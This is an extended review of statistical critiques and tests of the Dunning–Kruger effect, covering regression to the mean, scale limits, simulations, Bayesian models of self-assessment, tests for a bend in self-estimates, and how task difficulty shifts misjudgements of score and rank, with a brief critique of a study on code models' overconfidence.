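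Krueger and Mueller found that the errors at the top and bottom were no longer lopsided once they statistically removed either regression or the better-than-average effect. The worked example shows why their theory predicts this. Without general optimism, the bottom quarter overestimates itself by 30 points and the top quarter underestimates itself by 30. Without regression, everyone overestimates themselves by 12 points. None of the measures of insight that Krueger and Mueller tried explained the link between low scores and inflated self-ratings. High scorers did worse than low scorers in one respect, because they were more likely to ignore their own estimates of how others had done when they ranked themselves.

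Kruger and Dunning replied in the same journal, agreeing that an unreliable test can contribute to the errors of top and bottom performers but arguing that it "cannot fully explain this miscalibration". Feld and colleagues give a good reason to doubt Krueger and Mueller's result. When people took Krueger and Mueller's tests twice, their scores correlated at only 0.17 on the difficult test and 0.56 on the easy one. Sorting people by a score that is mostly luck puts skilled and unskilled people in every group, which makes any real difference between them disappear along with the false one. So Krueger and Mueller's failure to find an effect is weak evidence that there is none.

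However, their theory does not depend on that result. Replication Index's *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Explained* separates two arguments that Krueger and Mueller had treated as one: that test scores are an unreliable measure of ability, and that guesses and scores are imperfectly correlated, even with a perfect measure. If a researcher asks a student how many questions she got right on this test, and she got 60% right, then 60% is the true value, with no measurement error. She may still guess wrongly, and low scorers' guesses will still regress upwards.

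Kruger and Dunning's reply dealt only with test unreliability, as did the later correction by Ehrlinger and colleagues, which made little difference to the bottom quarter's error. In 2015 Dunning still cited these corrections as an answer to the regression argument. But McIntosh and Della Sala (2022) pointed out in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect* that height and weight show regression to the mean even when both are measured exactly. Both theories predict that the pattern will survive a correction for test reliability, so its survival isn't evidence for either one over the other.

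Feld and colleagues also say that Ehrlinger and colleagues made the wrong correction by dividing the slope of overestimation by the test's reliability, which would exaggerate the pattern. This is hard to reconcile with the published result, in which the corrected errors in rank were slightly smaller than the uncorrected ones. Any such correction also depends on how researchers estimate reliability, because different estimates capture different kinds of error (Schmidt, 1999). For example, comparing the two halves of one test detects lucky guesses but not a bad night's sleep, which lowers scores on both halves.

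Dunning had a better answer in a 2011 review, which Replication Index quotes. He argued that calling the pattern a regression effect only relabels it, because someone still has to explain why people's perception of their performance is so loosely related to their actual performance. That is a fair point, but ordinary uncertainty would explain the loose relation. Strong and weak students alike have little to go on when they have just finished an exam and have not seen the answers. The disagreement is therefore about whether weak performers are more uncertain than strong ones or wrong in a more systematic way, which a graph of four averages cannot settle.

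### The ends of the scale

The limits of the scale add to the pattern. Someone at the 5th percentile can place herself at most 5 points too low but more than 90 points too high, so random errors will raise her guesses on average. The opposite happens to someone at the 95th. In Kruger and Dunning's card-problem study, the bottom quarter could underestimate their scores by an average of at most 0.3 problems. Greenberg and Cobeta found in simulations that noisy guesses can create a small false effect on a test where many people get everything wrong or everything right.

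Magnus and Peresetsky argue that the limits of the scale explain the whole pattern. They studied 665 economics students in Moscow, who predicted their mark out of 100 halfway through a statistics exam and got a bonus point if they were within 3 marks. They first shifted the predictions so that the average prediction in each year equalled the average mark, which removes any general optimism. They then assumed that each student's prediction is the true mark plus a random error, kept between 0 and 100. In this model weak students predict too high on average and strong students too low, and the resulting curve followed the data closely.

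But the close fit depends on random errors with a standard deviation of about 30 marks, and the real gaps between predictions and marks had a standard deviation of 13. With errors that size, a student who deserves the average mark of 40 would almost never come near either end of the scale. The limits can therefore bend the line only near 0 and 100, not flatten it in the middle, where most of the students were. They probably matter more for percentile ranks, because a quarter of the group is always within 25 points of the bottom.

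### What happens with random numbers

Several researchers have reproduced the pattern without using any people. Replication Index describes a 2002 simulation by Ackerman, Beier and Bowen, who generated 500 pairs of random numbers, one standing for knowledge and the other for self-rated knowledge. They set the correlation between the two at 0.19, a figure they took from Kruger and Dunning's work. Both sets of numbers had an average of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. The bottom quarter averaged −1.22 on knowledge and −0.21 on self-rating, and the top quarter averaged 1.36 and 0.27. If these were real people, the ignorant would seem to have overrated themselves and the knowledgeable to have underrated themselves. The two errors are about equal because the simulation included no general optimism.

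Nuhfer, Cogan and colleagues (2016), in *Random Number Simulations Reveal How Random Noise Affects the Measurements*, used random numbers to test which kinds of graph mislead. Misleading patterns appeared in graphs of the error in self-ratings against the score, and in graphs that divide people into quarters and average each group, as Kruger and Dunning's do. A scatterplot of self-ratings against scores, with a fitted line, produced few false patterns.

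In the 2017 study, Nuhfer and colleagues also grouped people by academic rank instead of test score, which avoids using the score both to group people and to calculate their errors. The 448 first- and second-year students overestimated their scores by an average of 2.1 percentage points, and the 69 professors underestimated theirs by 2.4. The professors' errors varied less. Only 5.3% of all participants overestimated by more than 30 points, and Nuhfer and colleagues conclude that few people are "unskilled and unaware of it".

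These results challenge the popular picture but do not rule out a weaker version of it. Grouping people by academic rank mixes the able with the less able, since 11% of the first- and second-year students scored in the top quarter. The 5.3% is also a share of all participants, about 61 people, who must have scored below 70% to overestimate themselves by 30 points. If all 61 were in the bottom quarter, they would make up about a fifth of it. Participants also rated themselves question by question and were hardly optimistic, with an average self-rating of 74.8% against an average score of 73.6%. Without much general optimism, the large lopsided errors of the 1999 studies could not appear in these data.

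Nuhfer and Fleisher (2026), in *Unskilled but Aware of It*, extended the work to 11,229 people, who estimated their scores after taking the same test. They compared these people with the same number of simulated participants who answered at random. They estimate that at least 90% of the real participants took the test seriously and judged themselves reasonably well. People who clicked through without trying could account for nearly all of those who grossly overestimated their scores. A person who answers carelessly and then reports how well she would normally do looks unskilled and overconfident, but she may be neither. This is a serious concern for long, low-stakes, unrewarded tests, but a smaller one for experts answering questions about their own work.

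### Is the effect "autocorrelation"?

The best-known popular version of the statistical objection is Blair Fix's 2022 post *The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation*, on the blog Economics from the Top Down. Fix uses "autocorrelation" to mean correlating a variable with itself, though statisticians normally use it for a series of measurements that is correlated with its own earlier values. Let *x* be a person's test score and *y* their self-assessment. The Dunning–Kruger graph draws attention to how the gap between the two, *y* − *x*, changes with *x*. Fix argues that the result is an illusion because *x* is on both sides of the comparison.

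His demonstration uses random numbers for 1,000 imaginary people. Their scores (*x*) and self-assessments (*y*) are unrelated, so a scatterplot of one against the other shows no pattern. But when he plots *y* − *x* against *x*, a strong downward trend appears, and when he sorts the people into quarters, he gets a bigger Dunning–Kruger effect than the original study found. If *x* and *y* are unrelated and equally spread out, the correlation between *y* − *x* and *x* is −1/√2, or about −0.71.

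Fix is right that a correlation of −0.71 on such a graph is not evidence of a psychological difference between weak and strong performers. Researchers who compare it with zero are using the wrong benchmark, because they would get zero if people's guesses rose one point for every point of score. He also notes that the line for "actual" performance on Kruger and Dunning's graph carries no information. It plots each quarter of the scores against its own average percentile, so it runs from about 12.5 to 87.5 whatever the data. Feld and colleagues showed that when the scores contain luck, having them on both axes does create a false trend.

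But subtracting *x* from *y* does not create a trend by itself. Suppose a technician tests a bathroom scale with objects of known weight, subtracts the true weight from each reading, and plots the error against the true weight. The true weight is now on both axes. If the scale works, the errors show no trend, even if the readings vary slightly. If the scale is stuck at 70 kilograms, the graph slopes steeply downwards, because an object of 50 kilograms reads 20 too heavy and one of 90 kilograms reads 20 too light. The broken scale causes this slope, so it would be a mistake to dismiss it as a statistical artefact.

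In Fix's random data, people's self-assessments contain no information about their scores. For a measure of self-knowledge, that is the worst possible result apart from a negative relationship between guess and score, yet Fix treats it as the case where there is no effect. The first reader to comment on his post objected that in data without a Dunning–Kruger effect, people would know how good they are.

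### Why a flat line is still a finding

If self-estimates hardly rise with performance, the worst performers think they did about as well as the best performers think they did. The line relating self-estimates to performance could have been steep, and it is steeper in some groups than in others. Greenberg and Cobeta therefore call the effect of a noisy test or a limited scale "fake", but count people's habit of guessing close to the average as a real fact about them, even when the habit is rational. A co-author of the Nuhfer papers wrote in Scientific American that Kruger and Dunning had shown only that most people think they are better than average. This leaves out the flatness of the line, which general optimism cannot produce.

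Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, argues that the pattern matters in practice whatever causes it. Among more than 1,100 medical students on a rotation in obstetrics and gynaecology, those who got a D+ or lower on the final exam had expected a B− on average, and those who got an A had expected a B+. The failing students were about to treat patients while overestimating how well they had done. Dunning also describes a class of 95 medical students learning resuscitation, of whom 36 failed the assessment. Before watching a video of their performance, only three of the 36 realised they had failed, and only 17 did after watching it.

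The resuscitation study suggests that people can fail without noticing, but it does not show that poor performers notice less than others. If nearly everyone in the class assumed they had passed, the students who did pass were right only because they had done well. To show a difference in insight, researchers would have to test how well each group can tell its good attempts from its bad ones. The exam grades don't show a difference in insight either, since students would have given the same narrow range of expectations, from B− to B+, if they had all been equally unsure.

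A specialist's overestimate of her own score is therefore poor evidence about her insight, especially if her colleagues are nearly as good as she is. The same caution applies to her estimate of personal difficulty, because her error rate is simply the share of files she did not get right. Judgements of general difficulty avoid this problem. If a researcher asks each of the ten specialists how many files a typical colleague got right, the correct answer is the same for all ten. Subtracting it shifts every guess by the same amount, so the subtraction cannot create a link between a specialist's error and her own score. Luck in the scores would tend to hide a real link, because it puts some able specialists at the bottom. If the lowest scorers still gave the highest guesses for a typical colleague, neither regression to the mean nor the double use of a score would explain it.

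## Statistical tests that separate poor insight from noise

A plot of every person's self-estimate against their score, unlike a graph of four averages, can help show whether weak performers judge themselves less accurately than strong performers do. If everyone has the same insight, each extra point of performance raises self-estimates by about the same amount at every level of skill. The points then lie around a straight line, with about the same scatter along its whole length. General optimism lifts the line and regression to the mean flattens it, but neither bends it except near the limits of the scale.

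The lack-of-insight explanation predicts that a line plotting people's estimated scores against their actual scores will be flat among low scorers and steeper among high scorers. Suppose people take a 20-question test. Those who get 4 or 7 right have almost no idea which of their answers are wrong, so both groups estimate that they got about 11 right. Those who get 14 right notice many of their errors and estimate 14, and those who get 17 right estimate 16.

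Poor insight might also widen the scatter of estimates at the bottom, with some weak performers claiming 5 and others 18. But this happens only if people who don't know how they did guess all over the scale. If they all make the same comfortable guess, their estimates will be close together. A bend is therefore more direct evidence of poor insight than a wide scatter.

### A model of how people judge their own answers

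Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, expressed both explanations as versions of one mathematical model. In the model, a test-taker estimates her ability by combining what she believed about it before the test with her impression, after each question, of whether she answered correctly.

Her chance of answering a question correctly comes from the Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing:

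p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is her ability and β is the difficulty of the question. She has a 50% chance of answering correctly if the two are equal, and a 73% chance if her ability is one unit higher. The questions in this study had five options, so Jansen and colleagues added a one-in-five chance of a lucky guess, which raises these figures to 60% and 78%.

People can misjudge whether they were right, and the model represents this with an error parameter, ε (epsilon). It is the probability that her impression of an answer is mistaken. She thinks she was right either because she was right and recognised it, or because she was wrong and missed it:

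P(thinks she was right) = (1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

If ε is 0, a test-taker's impressions of whether she answered each question correctly are perfect, and if it is 0.5, they are no better than coin tosses. If a strong test-taker gets 80% of questions right and a weak one gets 40% right, then with ε at 0 they think they were right 80% and 40% of the time. With ε at 0.4, those figures become 56% and 48%. An impression of success is then poor evidence of ability, and a sensible person who knows this will hardly change her opinion of herself because of it.

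Her earlier opinion is the prior, a bell curve of plausible abilities centred on a value μ, with a high μ meaning she is optimistic. The model uses Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, to multiply the prior by the probability of her impressions. This gives her belief about her ability after the test, which the model converts into an estimated score.

Jansen and colleagues first simulated people who all had the same ε. Even when ε was 0, the weakest overestimated themselves and the strongest slightly underestimated themselves, because the prior pulled everyone's estimate towards the middle. Raising μ lifted all the estimates and made the errors lopsided, and raising ε made the line flatter. So an optimistic prior and equally vague impressions are enough to produce the Dunning–Kruger pattern.

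In the rival version, ε falls as the score rises:

ε = ε₀ − α × (score ÷ maximum score)

This is the lack-of-insight explanation. Here ε₀ is the error rate of someone who gets nothing right, and α is the amount by which that rate falls for someone with a perfect score. The two versions are identical if α is 0, so the test is whether α must be above 0 to fit the data. The versions differ most at very low and very high scores, which few people get, and averaging each quarter of the sample hides the difference. Jansen and colleagues calculated from pilot studies of 250 people each that they needed about 4,000 participants per test.

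### Results from 7,000 test-takers

Jansen and colleagues recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and gave them the closest available version of Kruger and Dunning's 20-question grammar and logic tests. Participants then estimated their scores and rated how difficult the test was. The researchers excluded anyone who twice failed questions about the instructions or finished in under five minutes, as well as repeated responses from the same internet address. They then fitted both versions of the model to the individual estimates.

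| | Grammar | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 3,515 | 3,543 |
| Average score, out of 20 | 10.2 | 9.5 |
| Average estimated score | 12.5 | 10.9 |
| Best fit if ε is the same for everyone | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Best fit if ε falls with score (lowest → highest score) | 0.45 → 0.35 | 0.50 → 0.35 |
| Typical gap between model and estimate, same ε | 3.76 questions | 3.97 questions |
| Typical gap between model and estimate, falling ε | 3.74 questions | 3.94 questions |

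The version with a falling ε fitted better on both tests, even after a penalty for its extra parameter. The Bayes factor, which measures how strongly data favour one model over another, was about ten million to one for grammar and higher for logic. A simple curve also fitted the estimates better than a straight line. Dunning, writing in The Psychologist, cited this study as evidence that the effect is more than a statistical artefact.

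But this difference, though firmly established, is small. Letting ε fall with score reduced the model's squared error by 1.0% in grammar and 1.6% in logic. Samples this large can show almost certainly that a slight bend is real. People's estimates were also so scattered that even the better model explains only about 9% of their variation in grammar and 5% in logic.

The fitted values of ε are also close together, at 0.45 for a grammar score of 0 and 0.35 for a perfect score. In the model, then, even the best test-takers misjudge about a third of their answers, contrary to the popular picture of clear-sighted experts. Still, the gap of 0.1 matters more than it seems. The model's equation can be rearranged as ε + (1 − 2ε) × p, so 1 − 2ε measures how strongly impressions depend on real success. In grammar, this figure triples from 0.1 at the lowest score to 0.3 at the highest. But it rises only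 from 0.17 to 0.24 between scores of 7 and 14, the range that includes about two-thirds of people.

Jansen and colleagues inferred ε from each person's estimate of her total score and did not ask people which answers they thought were right. They also report that changing the width of the prior has much the same effect as changing ε. So the weakest test-takers might notice their errors as well as anyone else but hold firmer opinions about their own ability. Their estimates respond less to how they did, which fits the lack-of-insight explanation but does not prove that they fail to see their mistakes.

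Luck may also add to the bend. Someone who knows none of the answers gets 4 of the 20 questions right on average by guessing, with a standard deviation of 1.8. People who score 3 and 6 may therefore know equally little, in which case we would not expect their estimates to differ. Strong test-takers guess less often, so luck affects their scores less. Luck could therefore flatten the line at the bottom even if everyone had the same insight. The model allows for guessing, but Jansen and colleagues had only one score per person on each test and could not check how much of the bend came from luck.

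Careless participants, like those Nuhfer and Fleisher described, could also cause the bend. If they had, the bend should have become clearly larger when Jansen and colleagues put the excluded participants back, but the results were substantially the same.

### Testing the scatter and the bend in IQ

A year earlier, Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, proposed two simpler statistical tests. They asked 929 members of the public to rate their own intelligence and gave them the Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test in which people find the missing piece of a pattern.

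The Glejser test checks whether self-ratings are equally scattered at every level of measured IQ. The researcher fits a straight line that predicts self-rated IQ from measured IQ, then correlates each person's distance from the line, whether above or below it, with their measured IQ. If less intelligent people's self-ratings are more erratic, the correlation is negative. Gignac and Zajenkowski tested 929 people and found a correlation of −0.05, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.01, so a strong relationship is unlikely but a weak one is possible.

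Quadratic regression tests whether the line relating self-estimated IQ to measured IQ curves. It adds the square of measured IQ to the equation and checks whether the fit improves. If people with low IQs lack insight into their ability, the line should be steeper at higher IQs. Gignac and Zajenkowski found it essentially straight. They concluded that the effect may be plausible for some skills but much smaller than earlier studies had reported.

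Hiller's (2023) *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* objects to how the two researchers scored self-ratings of intelligence. People marked one of 25 columns running from very low to very high intelligence, and the researchers converted the columns into IQs from 40 to 160 in equal steps of 5. Someone who marked column 20 received a self-rated IQ of 135, at the 99th percentile. Hiller thinks this person more likely meant something like the 80th percentile, an IQ of about 112. On the LessWrong forum, *the dunning kruger of disproving dunning kruger* makes the same objection and converts the published averages back into percentiles. This produces the familiar Dunning–Kruger pattern, in which the lowest quarter puts itself at about the 62nd percentile when it is at the 14th, and the top quarter puts itself at about the 70th when it is at the 84th.

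Hiller's objection explains why the top quarter in the original graph seemed to overrate itself, but it weakens the two tests less. It concerns the gap between a person's self-rating and true IQ, whereas the Glejser test uses the gap between the self-rating and the fitted line. Converting the columns to IQ in equal steps changes neither test's result. The unequal steps Hiller recommends could change both, but the middle half of the self-ratings fell between columns 16 and 20, where his conversion rises by a nearly constant 1.6 to 1.9 IQ points per column. Only self-ratings in the extreme columns would shift much. Hiller suggested rerunning the tests on converted data and acknowledged that he was assuming what people meant by their answers.

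A test for a bend needs a scale with equal steps. If people see a larger gap between "high" and "very high" than between "average" and "high", the scale alone can create or hide a curve. Jansen and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for a number of correct answers, since the step from 10 to 11 is the same size as the step from 15 to 16.

In *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?*, Hofer, Mraulak and colleagues (2022) showed 281 participants, mostly university students, a graph of how IQ is distributed in the population. Participants rated their own general, verbal, numerical and spatial intelligence on a scale from 55 to 145, then took the tests. When the researchers divided them into quarters, the Dunning–Kruger pattern appeared in every area except numerical intelligence. The Glejser correlation was negative and significant only for verbal intelligence, at −0.17. The other three were between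 −0.06 and 0.04. The quadratic test gave some sign of a curve for verbal and numerical intelligence, but neither result was robust, and the numerical one disappeared when the researchers removed a single participant.

Research on creativity gave a similar result. Lebuda, Hofer and colleagues (2024), in *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity*, asked 425 people in one study and 317 in another to think of unusual uses for objects such as a brick or a pen. Five or six raters scored the ideas. The participants judged their own creativity before and after the task, both in general and compared with others. The Dunning–Kruger effect appeared in every condition when participants were divided into quarters, but the Glejser and quadratic tests did not consistently support it. The creativity scores were quite unreliable, with an internal consistency of 0.53 in one study and 0.69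 in the other, which would make any real bend in the relationship harder to detect.

Lebuda and colleagues add that the Glejser test cannot distinguish overestimation from underestimation, so weak performers who erred widely in both directions would produce a negative correlation without being overconfident. In *Rethinking the Dunning-Kruger effect*, Gignac (2024) tested for the effect by combining fitted curves with LOESS, a method that draws a smooth line through the data without assuming its shape. He concluded that the effect has a negligible influence on a limited segment of the population. The website Clearer Thinking, however, applied the Glejser and quadratic tests to its own intelligence data and reported that both confirmed the effect.

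### Asking about each answer

All these studies infer insight from one overall self-rating per person. A person can guess her total correctly by luck, or misjudge it while knowing which of her answers were doubtful. *Skill and self-knowledge*, the study in which McIntosh and colleagues measured skill in a separate block of trials, also collected confidence ratings for individual answers. Its 151 participants, all current or former students, each attempted 90 pattern puzzles with two possible solutions. After each puzzle, they rated how sure they were from 1 to 4.

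The researchers calculated two quantities on the same scale. The first, d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well a person tells the correct solution from the incorrect one. The second, meta-d′, measures how well her confidence ratings distinguish her right answers from her wrong ones. The two are equal if she uses all the information behind her answers when she rates her confidence, so the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ shows how well she judges her own answers, given what she knows about the puzzles.

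Weaker performers were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The correlation between performance (d′) and this ability (meta-d′) was 0.66. But the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ was not reliably correlated with performance (−0.13, with a margin of error that included zero). The weaker participants had less information about each puzzle but used it as well as the others did. They were also less confident than the stronger participants.

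McIntosh and colleagues accept that a close link between d′ and meta-d′ fits part of the lack-of-insight explanation, but they consider the link almost unavoidable, because people cannot judge an answer using information they do not have. They therefore used path analysis, a method that divides a correlation among several possible routes, to test whether poorer insight made weak performers overestimate themselves. They concluded that the pattern was driven overwhelmingly by differences in performance rather than insight.

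Some of that is arithmetic, because overestimation is calculated by subtracting performance from the self-estimate. But the path analysis does show that people's overall estimates depended little on how well they could tell their good answers from their bad ones. This is compatible with the results of Jansen and colleagues, who also found worse insight among the lowest performers. Most of the pattern in their data would remain if ε were the same for everyone.

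*Unskilled and unaware* (2024), a study of exam results, tested whether students know how unreliable their estimates of their own scores are. Among about 650 students, the bottom quarter scored 46.8 on average but thought they had scored 71.0. The low performers who overestimated themselves most were also surest of their estimates. This could reflect poor insight, but it could also arise because, among students with similarly low scores, those who overestimate most are the ones who gave the highest estimates, and people who think they did well are probably surer of it at every level of skill.

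### What a second test can and cannot show

Luck affects all tests that use a single score. To remove it with the help of students' earlier grades, Feld and colleagues calculated

slope = covariance(overestimation, earlier grades) ÷ covariance(exam score, earlier grades)

where covariance measures how far two quantities vary together. Luck on the exam is unrelated to the earlier grades, so it drops out of both parts. The method fails if luck in the earlier grades affects the predictions, for example if a student who was lucky in her first year became overconfident. Feld and colleagues note that such an effect would hide some of the real relationship, and so they treat their corrected slope of −0.60 as a minimum.

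Feld and colleagues would have needed to look for a bend to find out whether the weak students were worse judges, because equally vague predictions from everyone would also give a negative slope. They fitted only a straight line, and 67 students are far too few to detect a bend. Dunning has said that his team now uses a separate measure of skill whenever it can. A study with both a separate measure and a sample as large as that of Jansen and colleagues could deal with luck and look for the bend.

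The same weakness affects a study of language models, *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025). It gave six models, all since superseded, multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages and asked how confident they were. Overconfidence, defined as average confidence minus accuracy, was highest for the weakest models and for rare languages such as COBOL and Prolog. Most languages had 1,000 questions, so luck had little effect on the scores. But the study used the same accuracy figure to rank the models and to calculate their errors, and it had no second test. Models that reported about the same confidence whatever the language would give this result. Six models are also too few to test for a bend. The correlations are hard to interpret because they relate accuracy to the difference between two measures of confidence, not to confidence minus accuracy. The study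 also reports identical correlations and p-values for the six models and the 37 languages, although a correlation of 0.775 among six models could not be nearly as significant as stated. The study shows that the models were badly calibrated in unfamiliar languages, but it does not separate poor insight from flat confidence.

### Why the studies disagree

Sample size explains part of the disagreement. If the line for another group bent as much as it did in the grammar data of Jansen and colleagues, a study of 281 people would have less than a 40% chance of detecting the bend, and a study of 425 people would have about a 50% chance. The negative results of Hofer and colleagues and of Lebuda and colleagues are therefore weak evidence against a bend that slight. A study of 929 people would have about an 85% chance, so Gignac and Zajenkowski probably would have found the bend if it had been there.

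Jansen and colleagues asked people how many questions they had just got right, which is the kind of judgement that Kruger and Dunning's argument concerns. Gignac and Zajenkowski instead asked people to rate their general intelligence, as did Hofer and colleagues, whose participants gave their ratings before seeing any questions. Such ratings probably reflect school results, reputation and self-image more than errors on a particular test.

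The wording of a question can also affect how much people overrate themselves. Students in a study by Hall and Smith, which PsyPost reported in *study finds little evidence of the dunning kruger effect in political knowledge*, rated their general knowledge of politics and mostly recognised that they knew little. Hall and Smith suggest that people are more humble about a broad subject than about a test they have just taken.

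The effect may also depend on the skill being tested. The lack-of-insight explanation suits grammar especially well, so Jansen and colleagues' grammar test was a favourable place to look for the effect. Hofer and colleagues found even tentative support only in verbal intelligence. They offer another explanation, that people care more about being good with words and so find it harder to admit a weakness. One study with one significant result in four areas cannot decide between these explanations.

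The main obstacle to testing experts is that the effect is small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a bend like those in the two tests of Jansen and colleagues, a researcher would need roughly 500 to 800 people whose skills varied as widely as those of the people tested. Ten heart specialists are too few and too similar in skill, and over a narrow range of skill a gentle curve looks like a straight line. Asking the specialists how sure they are about each of their forty files would give the researcher forty chances to check whether a specialist is surer when she is right. This could reveal a specialist whose confidence is unrelated to her accuracy, but results from ten specialists would not be enough to show that the weakest have the least insight.

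## How an easy or hard task changes who misjudges their rank

Kruger and Dunning's participants mostly thought they had done better than other people on the tests. On a task that feels hard, people tend to think they have done worse than others, and the best performers then misjudge their rank the most.

### Judging rank from how hard the task felt

In a 1999 paper, separate from the one he wrote with Dunning, Justin Kruger asked people to compare themselves with their peers on eight abilities, some easy, such as driving, and some hard, such as playing chess. On average, people placed themselves above the middle on the easy abilities and below it on all but one of the hard ones. Psychologists call the second result the worse-than-average effect. Kruger argued that people start from their own skill and allow too little for the skill of others. Someone who finds driving easy ranks herself high,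 although nearly everyone else finds it easy too.

Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman (2022), in *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty*, repeated Kruger's study with 756 American online workers and found the same reversal, but with smaller effects. Vanity cannot explain the reversal, because people who wanted to look good would not rank themselves below average at chess.

The effect can be large. Moore and Healy cite a study in which students gave themselves, on average, a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon. Against a randomly chosen opponent, the average chance must be about 50%.

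Ehrlinger's group calculated that students' estimates of their own rank gave a weight of 1.00 to their guess at their own score and −0.56 to their guess at the average score. If a test is harder than usual and a student lowers both guesses by 20 points, her estimated rank should stay the same, because the test is harder for everyone. With these weights, it falls by 20 × 1.00 − 20 × 0.56 = 8.8 points.

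### Who looks deluded on easy and hard tasks

Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006) used this mechanism to challenge Kruger and Dunning in *Skilled or Unskilled, but Still Unaware of It*. In three studies covering 12 tasks, including trivia quizzes and a word game, they varied how difficult the task seemed and asked people how they ranked against the other participants.

Ehrlinger and colleagues dispute the interpretation but summarise the results in the same way as Burson's group. People's estimates of their rank depended heavily on whether the task was easy or hard and only weakly on how well they had done. After an easy task, people at every level of skill thought they ranked high, so the best were about right and the worst were far too optimistic. After a hard task, everyone thought they ranked low, so the worst were quite accurate and the best were far too modest. On moderately difficult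 tasks, the best and worst performers were about equally inaccurate.

Burson's group explained this with a model in which everyone makes the same kind of error. People's guesses about their rank are noisy, and task difficulty shifts them all up or down together. Suppose guesses rise by only two points for every ten points of real rank, and average the 65th percentile after an easy task, the 50th after a moderate one and the 35th after a hard one.

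| Task | Average guess | Bottom quarter's guess (true rank 12.5) | Top quarter's guess (true rank 87.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65 | 57.5 (45 too high) | 72.5 (15 too low) |
| Moderate | 50 | 42.5 (30 too high) | 57.5 (30 too low) |
| Hard | 35 | 27.5 (15 too high) | 42.5 (45 too low) |

The easy row is close to Kruger and Dunning's humour study, where the average guess was also about 65. The bottom quarter's error is two-thirds smaller on the hard task than on the easy one because everybody guesses low on the hard task, and the bottom quarter's actual rank happens to be low. They have no more insight into their rank than before. Similarly, the top quarter is accurate on easy tasks because everybody guesses high and their actual rank happens to be high.

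If the ten heart specialists read forty routine files, most will probably think they did better than their colleagues, and the weakest will misjudge their rank the most. If the files are very hard, the best specialist may misjudge their rank the most. An employer who looked only at the size of these errors would learn more about how hard the files were than about how well the specialists judge themselves.

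### Why errors about score and rank move in opposite directions

Burson's group mainly studied rank, while Moore and Healy's theory covers both score and rank. It predicts that people overestimate their scores on hard tasks but think they did worse than others, and that they underestimate their scores on easy tasks but think they did better than others.

The reason is that people know little about their own results and even less about other people's. Before a quiz, a person expects some score for everyone. Afterwards, she has an impression of how she did, which is imperfect, so her estimate of her own score falls between the impression and what she expected. Her impression says even less about others, because part of her result comes from her own skill or luck. Her estimate of their scores therefore stays closer to what she expected:

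estimate of own score = *a* × expected score + (1 − *a*) × impression

estimate of another's score = *b* × expected score + (1 − *b*) × impression

If people combine the information correctly, the weights are

*a* = vE ÷ (vS + vL + vE)

*b* = (vL + vE) ÷ (vS + vL + vE)

Here vS is the variance in how easy quizzes are, vL is the variance in people's skill and luck, and vE is the variance of the errors in their impressions. As long as people differ in skill or luck, *b* is larger than *a*. (Moore and Healy's paper prints the second weight in the formula for a person's own score, apparently by mistake.)

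Suppose everybody expects 5 out of 10, vS is 4, and the other two variances are 2. Then *a* is 0.25 and *b* is 0.5. A weak, a typical and a strong person each take an easy quiz with an average score of 7 and a hard one with an average of 3. Each person's impression is correct on average.

| Quiz | Person | True score | Estimate of own score | Estimate of others' score | Error about own score | Error about own standing |
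|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Weak | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | +2 |
| Easy | Typical | 7 | 6.5 | 6 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Easy | Strong | 9 | 8 | 7 | −1 | −1 |
| Hard | Weak | 1 | 2 | 3 | +1 | +1 |
| Hard | Typical | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Hard | Strong | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | −2 |

The last column is how far above or below others the person thinks she scored, minus how far above or below the average she actually scored. For example, the weak person on the easy quiz thinks she did as well as everyone else but scored 2 points below the average, so her error is +2.

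The typical person's two errors have opposite signs on both quizzes, as the theory predicts. The last column also reproduces the result of Burson's group. The weak person misjudges her rank by more than the strong person does on the easy quiz, but by less on the hard one. Yet everyone has an equally accurate impression of their own performance and reasons correctly from it.

The estimates of others' scores are judgements of general difficulty. On both quizzes, the weak person's estimate is lower than the strong person's, so she thinks the quiz is harder. In this model, then, poor performers overrate their standing while thinking the task is harder than good performers do.

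### Moore and Healy's quizzes

Moore and Healy tested the theory on 82 students, who each took 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, six each of easy, medium and hard. Before and after each quiz, the students estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant, and they earned more for accurate estimates. Before the quizzes, they expected to score the same as the other participant, 5.36 on average.

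| Quiz difficulty | Average score | Average estimate of own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

On the hard quizzes, the students estimated their own scores at twice what they had earned and still believed that others had beaten them by more than a point. They must have expected others to score nearly 3, when the true average was 0.71, so they greatly underestimated how hard these quizzes were for other people. Across the 18 quizzes, the correlation between overestimation and overplacement was −0.64.

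Some of the overestimation on the hard quizzes may come from the limits of the scale. But the students who were least sure of their scores made the largest errors, overestimating more on hard quizzes and underestimating more on easy ones, as would happen if uncertain people fall back on their expectations.

Moore and Healy found no steady decline in either kind of error with practice, even though the students learned their own score and the other person's after every quiz. They doubt that experience will correct such errors, since people who already make sensible use of poor information have little room to improve.

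Experience can, however, change how hard a task feels. Moore and Healy cite studies in which new drivers thought they were worse than average and experienced drivers thought they were better. The same could happen in a profession, where work that was hard for a trainee becomes routine. Most of its experienced members would then think they were better than their colleagues, and the weakest would be the most mistaken.

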